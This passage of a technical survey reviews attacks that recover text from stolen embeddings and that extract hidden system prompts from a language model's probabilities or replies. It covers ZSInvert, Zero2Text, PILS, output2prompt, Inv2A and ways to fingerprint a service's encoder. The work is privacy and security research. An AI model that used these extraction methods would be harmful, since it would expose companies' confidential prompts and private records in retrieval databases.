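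As explained earlier, this test is easy to pass, and the published outputs are fragments. An email titled "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a phrase about "NROn Employee/s Complaint To the Public". A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". An email to a man called John about trades on a specific date became "future transactions may await John G", which has the right name and subject but no date. These are selected examples, so typical outputs are probably worse. Jha and colleagues don't report word-overlap scores. They also don't report the judge's answers for outputs paired with the wrong emails, which would show how often a generic business phrase passes.

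Some of the loss comes from the inverter, and they leave developing one for translated vectors to future work. A better translator alone may not be enough. Even when Ben-Tov fitted a linear map to millions of matching pairs, Vec2Text recovered no text exactly from the map's output. A similar limit appears with images. Schnaus and colleagues translated caption vectors into an image encoder's space without pairs, then generated pictures from the results. The pictures tended to show the right kind of scene but often lacked its details.

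Dar measured only matching, as did Schnaus and colleagues in their test on text encoders. The newer methods' near-perfect scores are therefore evidence that an attacker can find the map, but not yet that the attacker can read the texts.

### Hidden states and other kinds of data

Schnaus and colleagues also tested translation on averaged hidden states. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to imagine the scene in a caption and averaged its hidden states over the tokens it generated. They aligned these averages with the embeddings of an image model, DINOv2, without using matching pairs. On short captions, about 2% of the candidates were closer than the right one. On three sets of longer captions, alignment with Qwen3-8B's averages was unreliable for every image model. Averaging also reduces each text to a single vector, so the result provides little evidence about the hidden states of individual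 tokens.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a rotation to connect the early layers of one small image classifier to the late layers of another. With a rotation fitted without matching pairs, the combined network classified 96.6% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to 1,024 pairs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the scores were 31.2% without pairs and 34.5% with them. The two networks had the same design, which makes the task easier. For CLIP embeddings and word vectors, the method often still needed some known pairs.

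Current work on converting hidden states between language models uses matching pairs. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), for instance, trains its maps by running both models on the same set of prompts. An attacker who has only intercepted hidden states could not do that.

Translation without pairs also fails where the two kinds of data have little structure in common. Schnaus and colleagues tried 14 pairings, mostly of scientific data, and got results close to chance on six, including brain recordings with words and galaxy images with spectra. Text encoders were among the easiest cases. Linear CKA, a measure of similarity between two sets of representations, accounted for 69% of the variation in success. But computing CKA requires matching samples, so an attacker without them cannot use it to predict whether a stolen database can be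 translated.

### What the attacker still has to know or guess

Jha and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the stolen vectors represent text and what language the text is in. In their experiments, both collections also come from the same dataset and are cut into passages of the same length, which they do not list as an assumption. Dar's text tests, and those of Schnaus and colleagues, likewise drew both collections from Natural Questions. A real attacker would have to guess what kind of text the database contains and find a similar collection. mini-vec2vec depends directly on this similarity because it matches clusters one to one. If half of a company's database consists of invoices and the attacker's collection has none, some clusters will have no counterpart.

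The hospital results do not test this kind of mismatch, because the translator was trained on Natural Questions vectors in both spaces and was then applied to hospital records. This corresponds to an attacker who has stolen a large general database and a separate set of medical vectors from the same encoder. An attacker with a large medical database would train on that instead, and would probably do better if they could find enough medical text to embed on their own side. The closest test of mismatched collections again involved images. When Schnaus and colleagues took captions from a different dataset than the images, the share of candidates closer than the right one rose from 15% to 24%.

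A few leaked pairs can be valuable when combined with many unpaired vectors. GeoWarP used both to align images with captions, and with up to 20 pairs its error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. The competing methods, which included plain linear maps, needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's results with none, and one never matched them. ALGEN fits its map only to the leaked pairs, so an attacker who uses it with 50 pairs and 50,000 other stolen vectors ignores most of the useful data.

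Many attackers will not need to work from vectors alone. In their study of commercial encoders, Elaasar and Lopes assume that the attacker knows which encoder produced the vectors and can send it texts.

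## Querying the target encoder instead of training on it

An attacker who can query the target encoder can collect pairs of texts and embeddings before the attack and train an inverter on them, as Vec2Text does. The attacker can instead query the encoder during the attack to search for a text whose embedding matches the stolen vector. The search requires no training on the target encoder, so it works on a new encoder as soon as the attacker can query it.

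### What a trained inverter recovers

A study by Elaasar and Lopes provides a baseline for an attacker who first trains on the target encoder. They trained Vec2Text separately for the open encoder GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each inverter on five kinds of text, using 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long (about a dozen words). The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

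| Texts | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

OpenAI's encoder leaks the most in every row, but the encoders may not be the only reason. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter once, and they trained the one for OpenAI for 136,772 steps, compared with 34,194 for GTR and 45,592 for Mistral.

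A language model reworded the general instructions to make the paraphrases. Exact recovery fell for all three encoders, probably because the inverter tends to produce the most common wording. In one example, a question about strategies for managing a "distributed engineering team" became "What are the best practices for managing a remote team?" Other near misses change the content, as when a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults became one about its symptoms and treatment.

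None of these texts closely resembles the web search passages in the training data, so an inverter trained on millions of pairs can handle unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the original Vec2Text experiments and confirmed the published results on unfamiliar datasets, but found that the inverters did worse on text lengths that were not in their training data.

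### ZSInvert: a search guided by the encoder

ZSInvert, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces Vec2Text's trained inverter with an ordinary language model, which proposes words without seeing the stolen vector. The target encoder's embeddings then determine which proposals survive:

1. The language model receives a prompt and lists the 30 most likely next tokens for each text under construction.
2. The attacker adds each token to its text and sends all the extended texts to the target encoder.
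3. The attacker keeps the 30 texts whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the stolen vector, and returns to step 1 until the texts reach the maximum length.

Step 3 compares unfinished texts with the embedding of a complete one, which favours openings that mention the subject immediately, even if the original starts with something like "I am writing to". This is probably why the output is often a jumble of the right words. For example, an email about St. Lucie County, whose writer was printing something and was excited about a picture making money, became "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!"

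One search is not enough because the language model starts with no information about the text. The first search uses the prompt "tell me a story". Later searches prompt the model for a sentence similar to the best result so far, which makes the right words more likely to appear among the 30 proposals. After each later search, a second language model, the corrector, combines the results into one text, which becomes the starting point for the next round. Zhang and colleagues used nine rounds for passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search passages.

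The corrector is the only part that needs training. Zhang and colleagues embedded 400 MS MARCO passages with the open encoder Contriever and ran the search five times on each embedding. They trained the corrector, a three-billion-parameter model, to predict the original passage from the five results. Training took ten minutes on one graphics processor. Because the corrector takes only text as input, the attacker can use it with any encoder. The table shows the corrector's effect on 32-token MS MARCO passages. F1 measures word overlap between the reconstruction and the original on a scale from 0 to 100, ignoring word order.

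| Target encoder | F1 without corrector | F1 with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 |
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 23.0 | 50.4 |

The corrector made almost no difference for Contriever, the encoder used to produce its training data, and a large difference for the other three. It clearly transfers between encoders, but it is less clear whether it transfers between kinds of text. The training and test passages came from the same collection, so some of the gain may come from learning what search passages look like. Zhang and colleagues did not use the corrector on their other dataset, the Enron emails. Correction brought the words closer to the original but lowered the cosine between the reconstruction's embedding and the stolen vector (from 0.94 to 0.87 for GTR). An attacker therefore cannot use the cosine to check whether the corrector has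 helped.

On the emails, F1 ranged from 22 to 64. GTE-Qwen2 had the lowest F1 but the highest share of reconstructions that GPT-4 judged to leak something (92%), so the leak rate is a poor measure of how much of the wording the attack recovers.

The search tolerates moderate noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of the stolen vector barely changed F1, because the search needs only the ranking of the candidates and compares them all with the same noisy target. The noise shifts the difference between two candidates' dot products with the target by roughly 0.01 times the distance between their embeddings, which is usually too little to reverse their order. Raising the standard deviation to 0.1 reduced F1 to between 30 and 38, but it also made the embeddings useless for retrieval. Trained inverters need special preparation for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion*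 (2026), for example, trains a network to clean noisy embeddings before it trains the inverter, with up to 7 million texts.

For Contriever, F1 stayed near 50 for passages of 16 to 128 tokens, while the cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Two long passages share more common words by chance, so the steady F1 does not show that the search recovers long texts as well as short ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ZSInvert is less precise than Vec2Text, but they did not run the two on the same texts or compare ZSInvert with ALGEN. ZSInvert took about 90 seconds per passage and 30 seconds per email on one GPU, with open encoders that ran locally.

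### Zero2Text: a map fitted during the search

ZSInvert sends every candidate to the target encoder. Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues, sends only the most promising ones and estimates the embeddings of the rest. For this it uses a local encoder, which costs nothing to query, and a linear map W from the local encoder's space to the target's. ALGEN's map goes the other way and stays fixed, while Zero2Text starts with no map at all and refits W at every token:

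1. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposes next tokens. The attacker keeps up to 1,000 of them and drops any that are too similar to one another.
2. The local encoder embeds the extended texts, and the current W converts these embeddings into estimates of the target encoder's embeddings.
3. The attacker ranks the candidates, sends the best ones to the target encoder and receives their true embeddings.
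4. The attacker refits W to all the pairs collected so far.
5. The new W gives better estimates for the candidates that the attacker did not send. The attacker ranks all the candidates again and keeps ten texts for the next token.

Let E_t hold the local embeddings of all the texts sent up to step t, one per row, and let V_t hold the target encoder's embeddings of the same texts. The refit is a ridge regression:

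minimize ‖E_t W − V_t‖² + λ‖W‖²

W_t = (E_tᵀE_t + λI)⁻¹ E_tᵀV_t

with λ = 0.1. This is the regularised formula that Chen and colleagues tested for ALGEN, with the roles of the two encoders swapped. It has the same limitation: with fewer pairs than dimensions, W cannot represent every direction. But Zero2Text's pairs are the beginnings of texts that already resemble the stolen one. The map has to be accurate only in that neighbourhood, which probably takes fewer pairs than a map for the whole space.

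The ranking combines the language model's preference with the match to the stolen vector v. For a candidate with language-model score y and local embedding e, it is

S = z(y) + c · z(cos(eW, v))

where z rescales each quantity to have mean zero and standard deviation one over the candidates. The weight c is the average cosine between W's estimates and the true embeddings for the texts just sent. When the map is poor, c is small and the language model has more influence over the choice. As the map improves, the stolen vector counts for more.

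Kim and colleagues compared the methods in the test that TEIA failed, using 200 texts each from MS MARCO and PubMed, a biomedical collection. ALGEN and Vec2Text had the same 1,000 pairs of general web text as TEIA, which required 1,000 queries. Vec2Text could also query the encoder during the attack, with 50 rounds of correction and eight candidates per round. Each cell lists two Rouge-L scores out of 100, first for MS MARCO and then for PubMed.

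| Target encoder | Vec2Text | ALGEN | Zero2Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 9.2, 8.1 | 14.2, 13.8 | 18.7, 16.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 8.0, 7.9 | 15.7, 15.0 | 22.6, 19.9 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 8.3, 8.5 | 13.7, 14.2 | 25.6, 25.6 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 8.9, 8.0 | 14.8, 13.9 | 26.1, 24.6 |

Zero2Text scores highest in every comparison. When random noise overwhelmed text-embedding-3-small's vectors for the PubMed texts, ALGEN scored 8.9 and Zero2Text 9.7, so Vec2Text's scores are about what fluent text would get without any information from the vectors. The gap between Zero2Text and ALGEN is wider for pairs of adjacent words, with BLEU-2 scores on MS MARCO of 11 to 17 for Zero2Text and 2 to 3 for ALGEN. A stronger local encoder raised Zero2Text's Rouge-L on MS MARCO to between 24 and 29.

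These are still loose reconstructions. From a passage defining BACnet, a protocol for building automation, Zero2Text produced a sentence about "a BACnet protocol" that lets the devices in such systems communicate. The reconstruction has the right name and subject, but it goes on to call BACnet the most widely used protocol in the industry, which is not in the original. A language model can add plausible statements about a subject covered in its training data, and an attacker cannot easily tell them from recovered ones.

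Zero2Text also withstands noise better than ALGEN. Kim and colleagues tested both attacks against two mechanisms based on local differential privacy. At the strongest settings, ALGEN's Rouge-L on PubMed fell to between 8 and 10, no better than with random noise, while Zero2Text still scored almost 14. They do not report whether search still works at those settings.

### Does the comparison show that pair-based methods fail on other domains?

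Kim and colleagues conclude that methods based on pairs fail when the pairs come from a different domain than the stolen texts. Their experiment does not establish this, because it has no condition with pairs from the same domain.

Chen and colleagues' results for ALGEN allow a rough check. With an inverter trained on web text and pairs that apparently came from search passages, ALGEN scored 15.3 on search passages embedded by GTR. When Kim and colleagues took the pairs from web text as well, it scored 14.2. ALGEN had scored 38.3 when the stolen texts were also web text. For GTR, the large drop seems to come from stolen texts that differ from the inverter's training data, and changing the source of the pairs lowers the score by only about one more point. The effect may be larger for OpenAI's encoders, but the two papers tested different versions. ALGEN also did about as well on the biomedical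 texts as on the search passages, although biomedical writing is presumably less like the general web.

Vec2Text failed for a simpler reason, because it needs far more than 1,000 training pairs. When trained on millions of pairs, it recovered many of Elaasar and Lopes's instructions exactly, even though its training text was search passages.

The methods also used unequal numbers of queries. ALGEN used 1,000 in total, while Zero2Text used an average of 2,180 per text, or about 436,000 for 200 texts. Kim and colleagues tried ALGEN with up to 5,000 pairs and found diminishing gains, but those pairs presumably came from web text too. An attacker with queries to spare could notice from the first reconstructions that a database is biomedical, then send biomedical texts to the encoder to get better pairs. Vec2Text used even more queries, 3,144 per text, with a corrector trained on only 1,000 pairs.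 A sensible attacker would have used most of those queries for training.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that Zero2Text is the best of these methods for an attacker who wants to read a few texts and has no suitable pairs. It does not show how the methods compare when given the same total number of queries. An attacker who has leaked pairs but cannot query the encoder can still use ALGEN.

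### How many queries each method needs

Zhang and colleagues state that ZSInvert needs many fewer queries than Vec2Text, but they give no count. With their settings, each step after the first token produces 30 × 30 = 900 texts, so a search for 32 tokens takes about 28,000 queries. The opening search and nine rounds take about 280,000. Vec2Text's original training set had 5 million passages, so by this estimate ZSInvert needs fewer queries only if the attacker wants to read fewer than about 18 texts.

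Zero2Text's figure of 2,180 queries also follows from its settings. It sends 150 texts for the first token. After that, it appears to send up to 50 for each of the ten texts it is extending, and this limit shrinks by a fifth at every token. That gives about 2,150 queries, nearly nine-tenths of them within the first ten tokens. Because most queries are sent while the texts are still short, they total only about 14,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 for Vec2Text in the same test.

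| Method | Queries before the attack | Queries per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, five rounds | 8.8 million or more | about 6 | 4 seconds |
| ALGEN | 1,000 | 0 | not reported |
| ZSInvert, nine rounds | 0 | about 280,000 (estimate) | 90 seconds |
| Zero2Text | 0 | 2,180 | not reported |

The Vec2Text row is for Elaasar and Lopes's attack on text-embedding-3-small. The 8.8 million figure is a minimum because the corrector needs embeddings of both the training passages and the inverter's guesses.

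The comparison changes when made by price, because providers charge by the token. At OpenAI's 2023 price, Vec2Text's training pairs would cost about $35, while ZSInvert would cost roughly 50 cents per text and Zero2Text roughly 0.14 cents. Inverting 10,000 texts would therefore cost about $5,000 with ZSInvert, and take more than ten days on one processor, but only about $14 with Zero2Text. Zero2Text would take about 25,000 texts to reach $35. Price is thus a weak reason to prefer training, but accuracy is a strong one for an attacker who has the processors and wants exact wording.

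No one has compared ZSInvert and Zero2Text on the same texts. On MS MARCO passages embedded by GTR, ZSInvert's F1 without the corrector was 32. Zero2Text's ROUGE-1, a similar measure of shared words, was 26 with its usual local encoder and 35 with the stronger one. If these scores are roughly comparable, estimating most of the embeddings reduces accuracy only slightly and cuts the number of queries by more than 99%. ZSInvert's advantage would then come mainly from its corrector, which an attacker could probably retrain on Zero2Text's output.

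### Finding out which encoder to query

Both searches fail if the attacker queries the wrong encoder, whereas Huang found that a surrogate trained on leaked text-vector pairs works even when the attacker doesn't know which encoder produced the vectors. An attacker who has only vectors must identify the encoder from them.

The length of the vectors rules out most encoders, and the values can narrow the choice further. In *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values*, Xiao (2026) trained a small classifier to read a vector as a string of digits and choose among 68 combinations of encoder and task prompt (an instruction, such as "retrieval" or "classification", that some encoders take along with the text). From a single vector, it chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. Most of the difficulty was in telling apart prompts for the same encoder. Such mistakes are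 less serious for an attacker, who can try each of that encoder's prompts.

The classifier can identify only encoders from its training data. Because it reads raw digits, a secret rotation of the database would probably make it fail.

In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) identified the target encoder without a classifier. The encoders they studied store a scanned page as hundreds or thousands of vectors, one for each small area of the page. They first discarded any candidate encoder that could not have produced vectors of the right size and number, which left 2.77 of 13 candidates on average. They then embedded the same 2,000 public pages with each remaining candidate and chose the one whose vectors came closest to the stolen ones. This works because similar pages get similar vectors only if the same encoder embeds both. The method made no errors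 in 26,000 trials, each using the vectors of a single page.

The same approach should work for text encoders with different backbones, because their vectors for the same text have cosine similarities near zero. It would be less reliable when there is one vector per text, or when the encoders are related, such as GTE and E5, whose vectors already point in similar directions.

Liu and colleagues also tested the case where the true encoder is not among the candidates. A variant of their method, which compares the stolen vectors with public search queries, detected the absence 86% of the time from one page and every time from ten pages. They did not study private encoders. When they gave an inverter vectors from the wrong encoder, it recovered at most 2% of the words.

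In a search, the attacker sees the final cosine, and a low value is a similar warning. Zero2Text reached an average cosine of 0.69 on text-embedding-3-small's vectors for PubMed texts, but only 0.15 when random noise swamped the vectors. Querying the wrong encoder should also give a low cosine if its embedding space is unrelated to the target's.

If the database belongs to a search service or chatbot that is still running, the attacker can identify the encoder by querying the service. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, sent 20 questions on one topic, Harry Potter, and collected the passages that came back. They then searched those passages with each candidate encoder to find the one that returned identical results. Questions on one topic work well because many passages are almost equally relevant, so different encoders return different ones. When the service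 revealed the order of the results, the method identified all 53 encoders tested. With five unordered results, it was right about 95% of the time.

For chatbots that show only their answers, Garra and colleagues computed 30-token endings that, under one particular encoder, move a question about George Washington close to passages about Harry Potter. If the chatbot then reports that its retrieved passages are about Harry Potter, it probably uses that encoder. With ten such questions for each of 19 candidates, 190 in all, they were right for 92.5% of the 53 encoders tested. Always answering "unknown" would score 64%, because that was the correct answer for the 34 encoders that were not among the candidates. The method made only four errors, so it identified at least 15 of the 19 candidates.

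A service can make its encoder harder to identify by returning only documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. Raelijohn and colleagues found that with a threshold of 0.5, none of their specially written queries, such as random strings, revealed the encoder, but many ordinary questions still did. The threshold harms retrieval more with some encoders than with others. With LaBSE, it cut the share of relevant documents retrieved from 54% to 15%.

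An attacker who identifies the encoder may still be unable to query it. A company may have trained its own, or the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the vectors. Access to a search service is not enough, because it returns documents or answers, and ZSInvert and Zero2Text need the embeddings of their candidate texts. A secret rotation of the stored vectors also defeats both methods if the attacker can query only the original encoder. In any of these cases, the attacker needs leaked pairs of texts and vectors, or enough stolen vectors to translate them into the space of an encoder they can query.

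## Inverters that read output probabilities and replies

Many attackers see only a model's outputs, not its internal vectors. A chatbot service shows its customers the reply and, in some cases, the probabilities of possible next tokens. These attackers usually want a hidden prompt, such as the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a company places before every user's message. Outputs have a clear advantage for transfer because the probability of the token "Paris" means the same thing in every model, unlike the 500th number of a hidden state.

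### How much of the hidden state the output contains

The next-token scores, called logits, come from the rescaled last hidden state h and the matrix W introduced earlier:

ℓ = Wh

W has a row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and a column for each of the D numbers in h. Llama-2 7B has V = 32,000 and D = 4,096, so its 32,000 scores can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states this limit as a theorem. Researchers call it the softmax bottleneck, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) examines it as a possible reason models fail to match the word frequencies of real text. Because of this limit, most of the 32,000 scores are redundant for an inverter.

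To turn scores into probabilities, softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, Z. For token i, with row wᵢ in W,

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

Subtracting the log probability of a fixed reference token r removes Z:

log pᵢ − log p_r = (wᵢ − w_r) · h

The result, a log ratio, is a linear function of h. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of (1, 2), and that the full stop is the reference token:

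| Token | Row of W | Score | Probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |
| pet | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.64 | 3 |
| . | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The log ratios for "cat" and "dog" give the hidden state directly. The one for "pet" adds nothing, because it is always their sum. With a less simple W, the log ratios of D tokens give the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, which an inverter can learn to read just as well. If the D tokens' rows are independent, D + 1 probabilities therefore contain all the information in the last hidden state, which in theory determines the whole prompt.

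Two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens, even if their hidden states differ in size. The probabilities themselves still differ, and an inverter may depend on small differences. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Many tokens later, the probabilities of likely next tokens were almost the same as before the replacement, but those of unlikely tokens still showed the change. Two models can predict text equally well but disagree about which of two very unlikely tokens is less likely.

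### From Llama-2 7B to its larger relatives

Morris and colleagues' inverter reads the log probabilities of all 32,000 tokens. It splits the list into 42 pieces, and small networks turn each piece into an input vector for T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters. T5-base then reconstructs the prompt. They trained one inverter on the base version of Llama-2 7B and one on the chat version, using about 2.3 million prompts.

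Each position in the list belongs to a particular token, so this inverter works only on models with the same vocabulary. The Llama-2 models share one, so Morris and colleagues could test both inverters on the 13B and 70B versions without changing anything. The table gives token F1 out of 100. The assistant requests come from a dataset for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless.

| Target model | Instructions | Code prompts | Assistant requests |
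|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base (no transfer) | 77.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| 13B base | 54.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| 70B base | 53.0 | 52.1 | 44.8 |
| 7B chat (no transfer) | 75.8 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| 13B chat | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| 70B chat | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Inverters lose 11 to 28 points when transferred between base models and 23 to 40 points when transferred between chat models. The loss comes from differences between the models, and the size of the target hardly matters. When Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters on GPT-2 models of different sizes, the inverters also did about equally well, so larger models do not seem to leak less.

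They do not explain why base models transfer better. One plausible reason is that all the base models learned to predict similar text, which pulls their probabilities toward the same values. Each chat model then had its own further training on human feedback, which may have changed its probabilities differently.

The transfer test has no random-vector baseline, but the GPT-4 guesses described earlier provide a rough substitute. For Llama-2 7B Chat, those guesses had F1 scores of 25 on instructions, 30 on code prompts and 18 on assistant requests. The transferred chat inverter scores 15 to 18 points higher on instructions and assistant requests, but only about 7 points higher on code prompts.

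Morris and colleagues do not report exact matches after transfer, and a reconstruction with a high F1 can still contain an important mistake. For example, without transfer, their inverter turned a question about the rules of a "sit-and-go poker tournament" into one about a "standard Texas hold'em poker tournament", a reconstruction with a word-level F1 of 80.

### PILS: reading several steps of the reply

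Morris and colleagues also removed parts of the probability list and found that reconstruction stayed poor until almost all of it was restored. Their test shows which numbers that inverter had learned to use. The result is consistent with the claim that most of the list is redundant, because an inverter trained on fewer numbers can do just as well.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, built such an inverter, called PILS:

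1. The target model writes a reply to the hidden prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step.
2. At each step, the attacker records the log probabilities of a fixed random set of tokens and subtracts that of a reference token. In theory D tokens are enough. Nazir and colleagues used D + 100, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows in W.
3. A small network converts each step's log ratios into an input vector for T5-base, which writes the prompt.

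With a single step, PILS receives the same information as the older inverter and does at least as well. It exactly recovered 24.3% of instructions to Llama-2 7B Chat, compared with 17.0% for the older inverter. For the base model, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%. Compression also makes it practical to use many steps. When PILS was trained on 32 steps and tested on 64, its exact recovery for the chat model rose to 51.1%.

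Later generation steps help an inverter because some information about the prompt is hard to extract from the first hidden state, even though that state determines the prompt in theory. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts, and the prompt's words become easier to recover as the reply gets to them. In one example, PILS recovered the word "afraid" only after several steps, using the word "fear" in the reply as a clue.

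Compression also reduces the number of queries. Some services do not return every probability but let users add a bias to any token's score. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one, which reveals the gap between its log probability and that of the original top token. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older inverter needs one such search for each of 100,277 tokens, while PILS needs about 4,600 per step, based on an estimate of the model's hidden size. A provider can block the attack by removing the bias option, as some have done.

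### Moving PILS to another model family

Llama and Mistral models split text into different tokens, so their probability lists do not line up. Nazir and colleagues solve this with the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Let W_shr hold the rows of the source model's matrix for the shared tokens, and let ℓ_shr hold the target model's log probabilities for them. The attacker looks for a hidden state x that would make the source model produce similar output:

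minimize ‖W_shr x − ℓ_shr‖²

The attacker then computes the source model's full output for x, softmax(Wx), compresses it as usual and passes it to the inverter. The attacker needs the source model's matrix but only log probabilities from the target. No training or leaked pairs are needed, because the shared tokens replace the leaked texts that ALGEN uses. Each shared token supplies one equation, so a single output supplies thousands.

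The equations can determine x only if the models share at least D tokens, where D is 4,096 for Llama-2 7B. Its vocabulary shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral's, 13,324 with GPT-4o's and 9,651 with Llama 3's, so this condition is easy to meet.

The table compares token F1 before and after transfer. All the inverters were trained on Llama-2 7B Chat. The last two rows are for output2prompt, which reads only the text of replies.

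| Inverter | Target model | Instructions | Code prompts | Assistant requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILS, 16 steps | Llama-2 7B Chat (no transfer) | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| PILS, 16 steps | Llama-2 13B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| PILS, 16 steps | Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| output2prompt | Llama-2 7B Chat (no transfer) | 79.5 | 80.3 | 42.7 |
| output2prompt | Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

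PILS loses most of its advantage on language models it wasn't trained on. On Llama-2 13B, it beats the older inverter on instructions and code prompts but does worse on assistant requests (23.8 against 32.5). On Mistral, its score for assistant requests is barely above GPT-4's 18. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns features specific to the model it trained on, which make it less accurate on other models.

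PILS loses 34 to 37 points when transferred within the Llama-2 family, where the vocabularies are identical, and only another 5 to 10 when transferred to Mistral, so differing vocabularies are not the main obstacle. Part of the loss may come from converting the target's output by least squares, which discards anything the source model could not produce. The outputs of Llama-2 13B can vary in up to 5,120 directions, and those of the 7B model in up to 4,096.

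The conversion may also have an avoidable flaw. As printed, the equation matches scores with log probabilities, which differ from scores by log Z. In the four-token example, applying it to the model's own output gives a hidden state of (−1.29, −0.29) instead of (1, 2). Subtracting the reference token's values from both sides gives (1, 2) exactly. If the experiments used the equation as printed, a corrected version might transfer better.

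### Reading only the reply

An inverter that reads text can use any model's replies without conversion, but a reply contains less information than the probabilities it was generated from. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the reply "50", which could answer a question about the number of US states or about 100 − 50. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on single replies, it recovered no prompts exactly.

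Several replies to the same prompt reveal more about it than one reply does. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) collected 64 randomly sampled replies to each prompt and trained T5-base to write the prompt from all of them. This inverter, output2prompt, needed 30,000 training prompts and four hours on one graphics processor. It recovered 21.1% of instructions to Llama-2 7B Chat exactly.

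Zhang and colleagues then applied the inverter unchanged to replies from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2B. Token F1 fell from 79.5 to between 58 and 62, and exact recovery fell to between 6% and 9%. One prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" From GPT-3.5's replies, the inverter produced "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea?" From Mistral's, it produced a question about notable sea deities in Shinto, and from Gemma's, a multiple-choice question with Poseidon as an option.

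They call the transfer robust because the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed prompts stayed above 0.92. That is weak evidence, since directly asking Llama-2 7B Chat to reveal its prompt gave an average cosine of 0.86 and no exact matches. They also acknowledge that the method may not be suitable for recovering exact prompts.

Transfer looks better for system prompts. An inverter trained on GPT-3.5's replies had an F1 of 75 on both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, 61 on GPT-4 and 53 on Qwen1.5-110B. But GPT-3.5 had written all of these system prompts from a common set of instructions, so the inverter could learn their style. On real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, its F1 on GPT-3.5 was only 38, a larger drop than any of the changes of model caused.

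### Inv2A: one reply and a borrowed model

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inv2A, an inverter that recovers a user's prompt from a single reply. A T5 encoder converts the reply into a sequence of vectors, and an unmodified copy of Llama-2 7B Chat takes these vectors as input and writes the prompt. The encoder first learns to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, and is then trained on pairs of replies and prompts.

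The table shows how well Inv2A, output2prompt and GPT-4o recovered prompts from other models' replies, averaged over eight collections of prompts. GPT-4o received four examples and no training. Each cell gives token F1, then the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

| Model that wrote the reply | output2prompt | GPT-4o | Inv2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat (no transfer) | 60.2, 4.0 | 51.7, 4.3 | 65.9, 10.4 |
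| Llama-2 13B | 59.4, 4.3 | 56.8, 2.2 | 64.5, 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 53.4, 3.6 | 48.2, 1.6 | 54.3, 3.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.1, 0.0 | 44.8, 0.0 | 55.4, 1.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.1, 0.0 | 44.4, 0.0 | 54.4, 0.9 |

Inv2A transfers far better by F1 than inverters that read probabilities, losing about one point on Llama-2 13B and 12 on Qwen2. The Llama-2 13B figure may understate the loss, because GPT-4o's score rose by five points there, which suggests that the 13B model's replies are more revealing. Exact recovery drops by a much larger proportion, from 10.4% to 0.9% on Qwen2.

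GPT-4o's results also show how much of a prompt a capable model can guess from the reply. After transfer, Inv2A leads GPT-4o by 6 to 11 points on these prompts and by only 1 to 7 on assistant requests. A newer language model might well match Inv2A.

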